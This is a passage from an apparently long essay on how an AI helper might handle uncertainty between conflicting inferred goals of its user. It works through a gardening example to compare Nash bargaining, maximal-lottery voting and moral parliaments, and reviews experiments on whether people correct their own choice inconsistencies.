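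Using the unchanged garden as the disagreement point has a different drawback, since it gives every representative a veto. If the helper adds the fourth candidate from the previous section, which has a weight of 0.001 and favours the unchanged garden, its representative would refuse any change, and the helper would do nothing, as a maximin helper would. With the random dictator as the disagreement point, the same representative could insist only on a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the garden alone, but the other three would no longer agree on the mixed plot.

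### Voting on the plans

A vote needs no disagreement point. If the representatives compare the plans two at a time, and each vote counts in proportion to the candidate's weight, the meadow beats every other plan by 0.6 to 0.4, because beauty and wildlife both rank it first. A plan that beats each of the others in this way is called a Condorcet winner.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Leave the unchanged garden aside, and suppose the three candidates ranked the other plans like this:

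| Candidate | Weight | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.4 | Beds | Mixed plot | Meadow |
| Beauty | 0.4 | Mixed plot | Meadow | Beds |
| Wildlife | 0.2 | Meadow | Beds | Mixed plot |

The beds would beat the mixed plot by 0.6 to 0.4, the mixed plot would beat the meadow by 0.8 to 0.2, and the meadow would beat the beds by 0.6 to 0.4, so a majority would prefer something else to whatever the helper planted.

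A *maximal lottery* solves this problem by giving each plan a probability. Let M(x, y) be the weight of the candidates that rank plan x above plan y, minus the weight of those that rank y above x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every plan y,

Σ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all plans x. In other words, no plan beats the lottery on average, and so no other lottery does either. In this example, the maximal lottery gives the beds a 60 per cent chance and the other two plans 20 per cent each. If there is a Condorcet winner, as in the original garden, the maximal lottery simply picks it.

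Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that this is the only voting rule of its kind with two properties. If two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group may choose it too. If someone adds near-copies of one plan, the other plans' chances stay the same, and the copies divide the original plan's chance according to how they would fare in a vote among themselves. No rule that avoids lotteries has both properties. The original proof worked with fractions of an electorate, and Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended it to elections with a finite number of voters. A helper that used this rule could list ten slightly different mixed plots without affecting the meadow's chances.

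The vote uses only the order in which each candidate ranks the plans, so it ignores how strong the preferences are. If the meadow scored 51 for beauty instead of 70, and the mixed plot still scored 50, the meadow would still win by 0.6 to 0.4, despite scoring 0 for food. Bargaining keeps more of this information because it compares the sizes of the gains within each column.

Voting can also react sharply to small changes in the weights. Under the earlier 1/r² assumption about the gardener's mistakes, food has 57 per cent of the weight, which is a majority by itself, so the helper plants vegetable beds. A bargain with the unchanged garden as the disagreement point moves only partway towards the beds, giving them a 19 per cent chance and the mixed plot 81 per cent.

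### What Kosoy proposed

Kosoy has suggested both voting and bargaining, but to handle an AI's uncertainty about which hypothesis about the universe is true. Different hypotheses can imply different users with different goals. When she first described PreDCA in 2022, she considered either normalising and combining the utility functions found under different hypotheses, or holding a maximal-lottery vote on the AI's policy, in which each hypothesis has a vote weighted in proportion to its prior probability. She treated the ambiguity in one imperfect person's goal separately, and suggested resolving it with an arbitrary choice or a risk-averse method.

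*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* turns to bargaining instead. In the simplest version, the AI infers the user's utility function under each hypothesis, then picks the policy with the highest expected utility, counting each user's utility under the hypothesis in which that user exists. Kosoy doubts that this is the best way to combine the goals, because it doesn't allow for *acausal trade*, in which agents cooperate without being able to affect one another. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats one form of this trade as a bargaining problem. Agents in distant parts of a large universe may benefit from cooperating, because one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same.

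Kosoy therefore adds two steps. The AI infers each possible user's prior as well as their utility function, then carries out Nash bargaining among all the possible users. The disagreement point is the policy the AI had already selected. She assumes a single user under each hypothesis and leaves groups of users for later.

Neither proposal is about one person's rival goals, so applying them to food, beauty and wildlife is an extension. The vote is easy to extend by replacing the hypotheses about the universe with the candidate utility functions. With that change, the helper plants a meadow.

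The bargain doesn't extend as well. The helper would first select vegetable beds, which have the highest weighted average. With the beds as the disagreement point, no agreement is possible, because every other plan is worse for food. Bargaining would never improve on averaging for any set of plans, because a plan that was better for one candidate and no worse for the others would have a higher weighted average, and the helper would already have selected it.

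Kosoy's possible users can still find improvements, because they judge policies by their own beliefs, while the AI used its own prior to choose the first policy. Candidates could also have different beliefs attached. Suppose one candidate's representative wants food and thinks a dry winter is 80 per cent likely, while another's wants wildlife and thinks a wet winter is 80 per cent likely. Both would prefer "beds after a dry winter, a meadow after a wet one" to a fair coin toss between the two, since each would expect an 80 per cent chance of getting its way. But the gardener has only one set of beliefs, so at least one of these expected gains is based on beliefs that nobody holds.

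Acausal trade is a weak reason for bargaining here too. If Ruth wants only food, no wildlife-loving Ruth exists to carry out the other side of the deal. A large universe might contain a similar gardener who loves wildlife, but then the trade would be between two people.

### Parliaments and markets for moral theories

Philosophers have developed these ideas furthest for moral uncertainty. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out an idea that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make deals with small minorities. But the person actually follows the option with the most votes,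 to avoid choosing one with almost no support.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her 100 delegates consider only human welfare, and want the pie because she would enjoy it most. Thirty also count the welfare of animals such as pigs but not clams, ten count all animals, and twenty believe that eating pork is always wrong. Fifty delegates consider the linguine permissible, more than for any other dish. Newberry and Ord still expect the delegates to settle on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it.

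The garden is harder to settle. If the delegates make no deals, they expect vegetable beds with probability 0.4 and the meadow with probability 0.6. The food and wildlife delegates can both do better by pooling their 60 votes and casting 43 for the mixed plot and 17 for the beds. This raises the expected score from 40 to 42.8 for food and from 60 to 63.7 for wildlife, but lowers it for beauty. The mixed plot then beats the meadow by 43 votes to 40. But both groups would also gain by casting 38 votes for the mixed plot and 22 for the beds, and then the meadow would win by 40 to 38. So the helper doesn't know what to plant until someone specifies exactly how the delegates negotiate.

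The result can also depend on whether the parties settle several questions together or separately. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. She is evenly divided between two theories. One slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The other slightly favours helping homeless people and is strongly against killing.

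If the theories bargain over both questions together, each concedes the one on which it has less at stake. Jenny lets the two people die and funds the work on extinction, which scores 9 out of 10 on both theories. If they bargain over each question separately, there is nothing to trade, and the solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives an average score of 0 on both theories. Averaging doesn't have this problem when the questions are independent, because the best answer to each is the same whether they are settled together or separately. Newberry and Ord acknowledge a similar problem for the parliament. Separate votes can lead to a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another series, while a single vote on a whole lifetime of decisions would be impossibly complex.

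Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how bargaining handles risk. Maximising the weighted product of gains is equivalent to maximising the weighted average of their logarithms, so it favours options that give every party a reasonable expected gain, but it counts only expected gains. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, bargaining ranks dividing a donation between two charities no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one of them. Many people who want to divide their donations wouldn't be satisfied with the coin toss. For the same reason, a lottery between vegetable beds and a meadow can beat the mixed plot, even though the lottery is certain to score 0 for either food or wildlife.

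In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose a different disagreement point. They imagine a market in which each theory has a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. Without a deal, the person spends each share as the corresponding theory recommends. Plant (2022) explored this approach earlier in *Wheeling and dealing*.

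In their main example of a successful deal, Jane is evenly divided between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is bad. If each theory spent its half of her savings, one half would go to a fertility charity and the other to a contraception charity, and the two would cancel out. Both theories also see some value in bed nets that prevent malaria. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money spent on fertility, contraception and malaria. The theories value her spending at

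10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Dividing the money equally between fertility and contraception scores 0 on both candidate utility functions. The Nash bargaining solution is to spend everything on bed nets, which scores 3 on both.

In the garden, the food representative would own two-fifths of the land and plant vegetables, while the other two would turn the rest into a meadow. If every plan's score is proportional to its area, this divided garden is worth 40 for food, 60 for beauty and 60 for wildlife. At least one representative would do no better with the mixed plot, so the garden stays divided. But plans may work less well on small areas, and if the divided garden were worth only 35, 45 and 45, all three would agree to the mixed plot.

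Kaczmarek and colleagues also reply to the problem of separate decisions, suggesting that the options should be whatever plans the person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should treat them together. For a helper, though, this would make the choice of garden depend on how long a plan its computer can handle.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in a 2019 draft that bargaining was worse than at least one version of averaging. In the version they published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to averaging.

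### Is a hypothesis owed a share?

The main objection to using these methods for one person's goals is that a false hypothesis, unlike a party to a bargain, is owed nothing. The same objection applies to giving each candidate an equal say. If a cook and a birdwatcher share a garden, giving all of it to the cook is unfair to the birdwatcher. In Ruth's garden, the birdwatcher is only a hypothesis about what Ruth wants, so if it is false, ignoring it is unfair to no one.

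Nash derived his original bargaining rule partly from a symmetry condition, which requires that bargainers in identical positions gain equally. This is reasonable for two people with equal claims, but it is less clear why it should apply to two guesses about Ruth's utility function.

Bargaining can greatly reduce the expected score. Suppose the helper is 90 per cent sure that the goal is food, gives wildlife the other 10 per cent, and uses the unchanged garden as the disagreement point. The wildlife representative can still veto vegetable beds, so the bargain is a lottery with a one-third chance of the beds and a two-thirds chance of the mixed plot. This lottery averages about 70 points on the original scales, while planting the beds would average 90.

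The best reply to the objection is that this calculation relies on the original scales, and the helper doesn't know the right ones. With the original weights, vegetable beds have a lower average than the unchanged garden if wildlife points are worth more than about 5.7 times as much as first assumed, and the meadow does if food points are worth more than 2.5 times as much. The mixed plot is better than the unchanged garden on any scale and with any weights. A helper could therefore accept the bargain as protection against a mistake about the scales, without believing that it owes the candidates anything.

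That protection comes from requiring every candidate to gain, which a cautious helper could do without any bargaining. Nash's rule adds a way to choose among the plans that meet this requirement. Suppose an orchard would gain 15 points for food, 30 for beauty and 35 for wildlife. A helper that picks the plan with the larger minimum gain would choose the mixed plot, whose minimum is 20, over the orchard, whose minimum is 15. But doubling the food column raises the orchard's minimum to 30 and leaves the mixed plot's at 20, which reverses the choice. Under Nash's rule, the mixed plot scores 24.6 and the orchard 23.4, and doubling a column never changes which plan scores higher.

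Bargaining gives the same answer on every scale, but that answer can still be wrong. As the calculation with units showed, bargaining in effect treats 30 points of food, 20 of beauty and 25 of wildlife as equally valuable. Those figures come from the available plans and the disagreement point, not from how much each goal would matter to the gardener. A helper with good evidence about the scales should use it, but bargaining gives it no way to do so.

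If the goal is indeterminate, none of the candidates is simply false. They still aren't owed anything, but the choice of units is arbitrary, so a rule that doesn't depend on units is more appealing. Someone still has to choose the disagreement point.

The objection is different for Tom, who really does want food, beauty and wildlife, so space for the birds isn't wasted on him. But because all three goals are his, if he can supply a common scale for them, the helper should maximise the total on that scale, even if one goal is then met less well than before. Bargaining is more useful if he can't supply such a scale.

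## Whether conflicting candidates show a divided person

A compromise suits a gardener who wants food, beauty and wildlife, but it wastes land if the gardener wants only one of them. A helper that has inferred all three goals might think it already knows which kind of gardener it has:

1. The gardener's behaviour fits the goals of food, beauty and wildlife.
2. These goals conflict, because no garden is best for all three.
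3. So the gardener is in conflict.

Conflicting candidates don't show that a person is divided, because people's behaviour often fits goals they don't have. A beginner at chess who only wants to win will also try to keep her pieces and capture her opponent's. Her moves might fit "win", "keep your pieces" and "capture pieces" about equally well, and these goals conflict whenever winning requires a sacrifice. She isn't torn between them, but she doesn't play well enough for her moves to show which one she has. Ruth, the clumsy gardener who wants only food, is in the same position.

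The conflict may not arise in the gardener's own life. One set of habits served all three goals fairly well until the helper arrived. The candidates differ most over the vegetable beds and the meadow, which the gardener couldn't have created without the helper.

Conflicting candidates are some evidence that a person is divided, but the evidence may be weak. Suppose one gardener in five is torn between goals and the rest are single-minded but clumsy. If the behaviour of 90 per cent of the torn gardeners and 60 per cent of the clumsy ones yields conflicting candidates, finding them raises the probability that a gardener is torn from 20 per cent to only 27 per cent.

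### How a torn person can look single-minded

A narrow spread doesn't rule out conflict either. Suppose a gardener with five beds argues with herself every March about vegetables and wildflowers, and always settles on three beds of vegetables and two of wildflowers. Her choices never contradict each other, so she could score a perfect 1 on Afriat's index of consistency. An observer could describe her as having a single goal, a particular blend of food and wildlife. If she carries out her compromise skilfully, that blend may get nearly all the weight, and the observer won't be able to detect the yearly argument from the spread.

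The blend of candidate utility functions predicts the gardener's behaviour well until the helper offers her something new. She may want vegetables and wildflowers in a ratio of three to two, or she may have promised herself to keep two beds for wildflowers and use the rest for food. With five beds, either would lead her to plant three with vegetables and two with wildflowers. If the helper gives her fifteen, the ratio implies nine beds of vegetables and six of wildflowers, while the promise implies thirteen and two. So the helper needs to know how she reached the compromise, even though it can predict what she does with five beds.

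### Theories of people with several motives

In 2002, the mathematician Gil Kalai and the economists Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed a model of a person with several motives. The person has several rankings of the options, and each choice is the best available option on at least one of them. They asked how few rankings could explain a given set of choices, and proved that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices among N options. The four garden plans, for example, form eleven menus of two or more, which allow 20,736 patterns of choice. A single ranking can explain only 24 of these patterns, but three rankings are enough to explain any of them.

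To see why, suppose the gardener doesn't choose the unchanged garden when all four plans are available. We can make three rankings, each with a different one of the other plans first and the unchanged garden second. If the gardener chooses the meadow, the beds or the mixed plot from some menu, the ranking with that plan first explains the choice. If the gardener chooses the unchanged garden, at least one other plan must be missing from the menu, and the unchanged garden is the best option left in the ranking that puts the missing plan first.

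Someone who chose by rolling dice would therefore look like a person with three motives. Several motives explain a person's choices only if there are far fewer motives than options. Kalai and his co-authors also showed that, as the number of options grows, almost all patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings. If two motives accounted for all of someone's choices among twenty options, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

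Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman (2007) treated each choice as a compromise, such as the result of a vote, among motives a person holds at the same time. Many sets of motives could lead to the same choices, so they looked for conclusions about the person's welfare that hold under all of those sets. Their method gives bounds on welfare instead of a single figure. In the garden, for example, the mixed plot is better than the unchanged garden however much each motive counts, but replacing vegetable beds with a meadow could be anything from a loss of 100 points to a gain of 100.

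The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *Hard Choices* (1986) that a rational person can act without first resolving a conflict of values. Such a person has a set of acceptable ways to value the options, including blends of the conflicting values, and may choose any option that is best according to at least one of them. This allows the gardener to choose the beds, the meadow or the mixed plot, but not the unchanged garden. The mixed plot qualifies only because of the blends, since it isn't the best plan for any single goal. If food and wildlife count equally and beauty doesn't count, it scores 57.5, while the beds and the meadow score 50 each.

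The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some choices are hard because the options are *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains her argument with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where only taste matters. Someone who has tried both may find neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, and the person prefers pie with whipped cream to pie without it, then adding cream should make the pie tastier than the sorbet, but often it doesn't. Ignorance can't easily explain this, because people are the authorities on what tastes good to them.

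Goodman concludes that AI can't and shouldn't resolve hard choices. A utility function gives each option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. If Alice picks the pie, a helper using this model will infer that she likes it at least as much as the sorbet, when the two may be on a par. On Chang's view, a person facing a hard choice can create a reason for an option by committing to it, and a helper that chose for her would take away that opportunity.

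This is a good argument against relying on a single utility function, but a set of them can represent parity. Every function in the set could rate pie with cream above plain pie, while some rate the sorbet above both and others rate it below both. The helper's candidate functions disagree in the same way, so the helper could infer the same set from a person whose options are on a par and from a person who is merely clumsy.

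A more radical idea is that every agent is a coalition. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described a mind as a collection of many simpler agents, and some AI safety researchers now want to model agents as groups of subagents that bargain, vote and bid for control, partly because a weighted sum of goals can't express fairness between them. Suppose two subagents each want as much cake as possible, and each extra slice is worth as much to them as the last. Maximising a weighted sum gives all the cake to the subagent with more weight, and if the weights are equal, every division scores the same. But a coalition might prefer tossing a coin for the cake to giving it all to either subagent, a preference no maximiser of expected utility would have.

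A coalition of subagents that settles its disputes efficiently often looks like a single agent. If the subagents can use lotteries, and no other plan would be better for one of them without being worse for another, their plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, as a single agent with that utility function would. The coalition is easiest to detect when it bargains badly, but its behaviour may then be hard to distinguish from ordinary incompetence.

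### Kosoy's case for treating people as single agents

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy responds to the common objection that people have no utility function to infer because behavioural economists have found them to be irrational. She suspects that much of this research doesn't replicate, but her main reply is that we recognise irrational behaviour as irrational. When people learn about a mistake, they change what they do, unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. She takes this as a sign that the irrationality isn't a basic fact about what people want. It could come from limited computing power or information, from errors that would vanish as the person became more capable, or from random noise.

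She replies separately to the objection that a person might consist of several agents, or might want different things at different times. She says the theory may have to be extended to cover such people, but that the agents might also behave as one because of *superrationality*, the idea that agents who reason alike can cooperate because each expects the others to reach the same decision. For example, suppose a gardener wants to rest today but will want a harvest in August. The gardener's present and future selves may both do better by sticking to a fair schedule than by each doing as they like.

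Kosoy compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass. The sun has no exact boundary, so its centre of mass isn't perfectly defined, but astronomers can still use the concept. She prefers to start with the simplest model, a person with one goal, and abandon it only once researchers understand it well and it is clearly inadequate. She doesn't expect philosophical argument alone to settle the question.

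This is a reasonable research strategy, but neither reply shows that a particular person has one goal. Superrational cooperation requires parts that can reason about each other, and a craving for cigarettes probably can't. If the parts do cooperate, the helper still has to work out the terms, as with the gardener's promise about her wildflowers. The point about irrationality covers only the inconsistencies that people would correct once they noticed them, and it would take experiments to find out how many they would correct.

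### Do people correct their own inconsistencies?

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted their choices to follow certain rules. Under one rule, transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Under another, someone who picks A from a menu of A, B and C should also pick A when C isn't available. Participants could let a rule choose between lotteries for them or make the choice themselves, knowing that the decision might determine their pay. They accepted the six standard rules about 85 per cent of the time. To check that people weren't accepting everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the transitivity example. Participants accepted only about 10 per cent of those.

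The participants then chose between lotteries that tended to make people break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed participants each case in which they had broken a rule they had accepted, and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of the 468 violations, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the contradiction in place in 37 per cent.

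This partly supports Kosoy's view, but how often people corrected their violations depended heavily on the rule. They corrected 78 per cent of their violations of the menu rule and 66 per cent of those of transitivity. They corrected only 34 per cent of their violations of independence, the rule that a preference between two lotteries shouldn't change when each is mixed in the same way with a third. They may reject independence in practice or not understand how it applies.

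In a follow-up with 500 people online, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only independence and its opposite. For each rule, participants changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of violations. People who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to drop the rule, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. So someone who revises a choice to match a rule may just be deferring to it.

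Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data, allowing for each person having supplied several observations. They found that people revising their choices favoured the standard rules over their opposites, but that only the menu rule and transitivity accounted for this. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the menu rule. Participants corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the rule and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite. The difference is clear, but most inconsistencies remained. About half the participants also accepted the opposite rule, so many of them probably didn't understand it.

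Bayle and colleagues conclude that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. That conclusion may be too strong. One of the other four rules is that people should make the same choice each time they face the same options, and participants in the original experiment corrected 79 per cent of their violations of it. The comparison with the opposite rule was based on only seven violations, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

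In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the original design made the rules look too attractive. They left out the opposite rules, let participants revise all their choices and showed which of the lotteries' outcomes would occur together. In one problem, the lotteries appeared in a table, and a random draw decided which column would pay out.

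| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first has a 62 per cent chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58 per cent for the second. By a standard rule, the first is therefore the better choice. But someone who chooses it may get nothing and know that the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to choose the second.

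The main analysis covered 237 people and four rules, which gave 948 cases. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant later corrected it and endorsed the rule, and as intentional if the participant kept breaking the rule and didn't endorse it. About a quarter of the cases were clearly one or the other, and of these, 70 per cent were intentional. About half the participants could themselves be classified. Of those, 24 per cent never broke a rule, 24 per cent broke rules only by mistake, and 52 per cent broke at least one intentionally.

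We can't estimate from the two experiments what share of everyday inconsistencies are mistakes, because both used lotteries chosen to produce violations. Intentional violations aren't necessarily signs of conflict. Someone who wants money and dislikes regret may have a single, stable goal that is missing from the observer's list. The closest sign of conflict may be the 37 per cent of violations in which Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Tiredness may partly explain even these. Participants left 31 per cent of contradictions in place at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last, although this difference could be due to chance.

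### Different answers to the same question

People also contradict themselves when they know they are answering the same question again. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked participants to choose between the same pairs of lotteries several times. In one part of the experiment, they asked each question three times in a row and told participants so in advance. A large majority still gave different answers to some repeated questions, mainly those in which neither lottery was clearly better. Some paid a small fee to have a coin flip decide.

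Forgetting can't explain this, and careless mistakes can't easily explain why people would pay for a coin toss. Expected utility can't explain it either, because a toss between two options is never better than the better option. A coalition that wanted to be fair to its members might pay for the toss. A person with one goal might also pay, either because they find the options hard to compare or because they wrongly think that varying their answers spreads the risk. The experiment shows that some inconsistency is deliberate, but not that the person has conflicting goals.

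*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) examined how choices change with practice. Over five rounds, the share of participants who broke the independence rule fell from 32 to 25 per cent, and the share whose attitude to risk was unstable fell from 36 to 26 per cent. Violations of transitivity and several other rules also became rarer. But the share who violated decisiveness, the requirement to choose something instead of putting off the choice, stayed about the same. We would expect this if practice removes mistakes but leaves conflict unresolved, though people may also put off choices for other reasons, such as caution or lack of interest.

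### Looking for two systems in the brain

In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues looked for conflicting motives by scanning people's brains while they chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, with delays of up to six weeks. Some areas associated with reward were more active when one of the sums was available immediately, while areas associated with deliberation were active whatever the delay. When people could have had money immediately but chose to wait, the deliberative areas were relatively more active. The researchers concluded that an impatient system competes with a more patient one.

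Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) disputed this. They offered people $20 immediately or a larger sum later, and used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued the delayed sums. Activity in several of the areas that had been linked to impatience rose and fell with that value, even when the reward was months away. Those areas may therefore have responded more strongly to immediate rewards in the earlier study simply because people value such rewards more.

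Neither result settles whether a person has one goal. Two systems can serve the same goal, as a driver's reflexes and map-reading both help to reach the destination. A single measure of value can also result from competing goals, just as a divided parliament can reach a single decision. Even if a helper could scan the gardener's brain, it would need a theory of which differences between systems count as differences between goals.

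### Tests a helper could use

A helper could give the gardener time and practice, then infer the spread of candidates again. If the gardener is clumsy and wants only food, better habits should shift weight towards the candidates that value only food. If the gardener is torn, the helper should see a steadier compromise or continued hesitation. But mistakes based on false beliefs don't go away with practice. A gardener who thinks tomatoes need soaking will water them too much every year. The spread can also shrink without resolving the conflict, because a tired person may adopt a simple rule to avoid thinking about the choice again.

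The helper could instead point out an inconsistency, such as feeding the birds in winter but cutting down the hedge where they nest in spring. If the gardener says "I didn't know they nested there" and leaves the hedge alone, the cutting was probably a mistake. To check that the gardener isn't just agreeing, the helper could sometimes suggest the opposite correction, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with their reversed rules. If the gardener accepts whichever correction the helper proposes, the answers are weak evidence of what the gardener wants.

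A person can also sincerely endorse a goal that they adopted to justify an earlier choice. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, model people who adapt their preferences to justify past choices, including mistakes. In their theory, a person's later choice maximises a weighted sum of its ordinary benefits and how well it fits a rationale for the earlier choice. For example, a gardener who regrets buying an expensive greenhouse might decide that growing food matters most, then spend every summer growing tomatoes to make the purchase look sensible. If the helper asked, the gardener would honestly say that the goal was food. The helper could compare this answer with the gardener's choices before the purchase.

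People who aren't fully confident in a choice don't necessarily think they could have chosen better. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people to rate eight possible reasons for their lack of full confidence in some of their choices. In choices involving risk, the top-rated reason suggested room for improvement only 22 per cent of the time. The most common top-rated reason, given for half of these choices, was that the chosen option was risky. A gardener who is unsure about planting beans, for example, may only be worried about frost.

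The reasons could still be useful. One of the eight was that there is more than one right way to think about what one wants, which is close to what Chang calls a hard choice. Another was that the person hadn't thought carefully enough about what they wanted, which suggests that more thought might help. Bernheim and colleagues also tested whether people understood their options, and found that these checks catch real errors but miss many others. A helper could at least make sure the gardener knows what a meadow looks like in February.

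People sometimes accept inconvenience to limit their own future choices. A gardener might give a neighbour the key to the shed each spring to avoid being tempted to cut the hedge. This suggests that the gardener expects to want something different later and doesn't want to act on it. But a clumsy gardener with one goal might do the same after cutting the wrong hedge three years in a row. People who refuse to limit their choices may also be torn. They may not foresee the temptation, or neither motive may be strong enough to make them rule out acting on the other. When a torn gardener does hand over the key, the decision shows which motive was stronger at the time, but doesn't establish which should take priority.

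The helper can also check whether the gardener's choices change with context. If the gardener plants vegetables after visiting the allotments and wildflowers after walking in the woods, random clumsiness is a poor explanation. But a person's choice can also change because the new context gives them information. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the example of a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon instead of steak, then switches to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. The diner may want only a good meal and take the extra dishes as a sign that the cook can be trusted with a steak.

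Systematic mistakes also vary with context, as when an irrelevant number changes how much someone will pay. Kalai and his co-authors proved that an observer who can add motives freely will always find enough of them to fit past choices. The helper should therefore predict what the gardener will choose in a new context. The case for conflict is stronger if two motives predict those choices much better than one goal with a realistic account of mistakes.

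### What the helper should do

If the candidates conflict because the gardener makes mistakes, the helper should keep looking for the gardener's one goal, and correcting the mistakes will help the gardener too. If the gardener is torn between goals, more evidence of this kind won't reveal a single goal behind them. The helper should then find a fair compromise or leave the decision to the gardener.

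Until the agent knows whether the gardener has a single goal or is torn between several, it can account for both possibilities. If the gardener has a single goal, vegetable beds average 58 points and the mixed plot averages 55, using the original weights and scales. If a torn gardener would care 40 per cent about food, 20 per cent about beauty and 40 per cent about wildlife, the beds would score 49, the meadow 54 and the mixed plot 56. If q is the probability that the gardener is torn, the beds average 58 − 9q and the mixed plot averages 55 + q, so the mixed plot is better than the beds when q is above 30 per cent.

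In the earlier example, the spread alone raised the probability that the gardener is torn to 27 per cent, not quite enough to justify planting the mixed plot. Suppose the helper then points out two conflicting choices, and the gardener understands both but stands by them. If torn gardeners do this 70 per cent of the time and clumsy ones 30 per cent, the probability rises to 47 per cent, and the helper should plant the mixed plot. So even an unreliable test can change the plan. The test would be useless if the helper treated the original weights as the gardener's real shares, because it could not then represent the difference between Ruth and Tom.

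Compromise isn't right for every divided person. Bargaining rules work well in a garden because plants can share the space, but someone torn between staying near ageing parents and taking a job abroad may find moving halfway worse than either. Some motives also shouldn't get a share. A smoker who is trying to quit has a real desire to smoke, but a helper that bought half as many cigarettes out of fairness would serve a desire the smoker wants to be rid of. The helper has to ask which motives the person accepts as their own, and the answer may be a rationalisation.

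When the options are on a par, Goodman is right that the helper should leave the choice to the person. The helper can still rule out the unchanged garden, correct any false beliefs about the other plans, and start with work that suits all of them, such as improving the soil. If the gardener then commits to a meadow, the helper should treat that commitment as a new reason to plant one. If it treated the commitment only as more noisy evidence of a goal that was already fixed, it might conclude that the gardener had made a mistake and plant beans instead.
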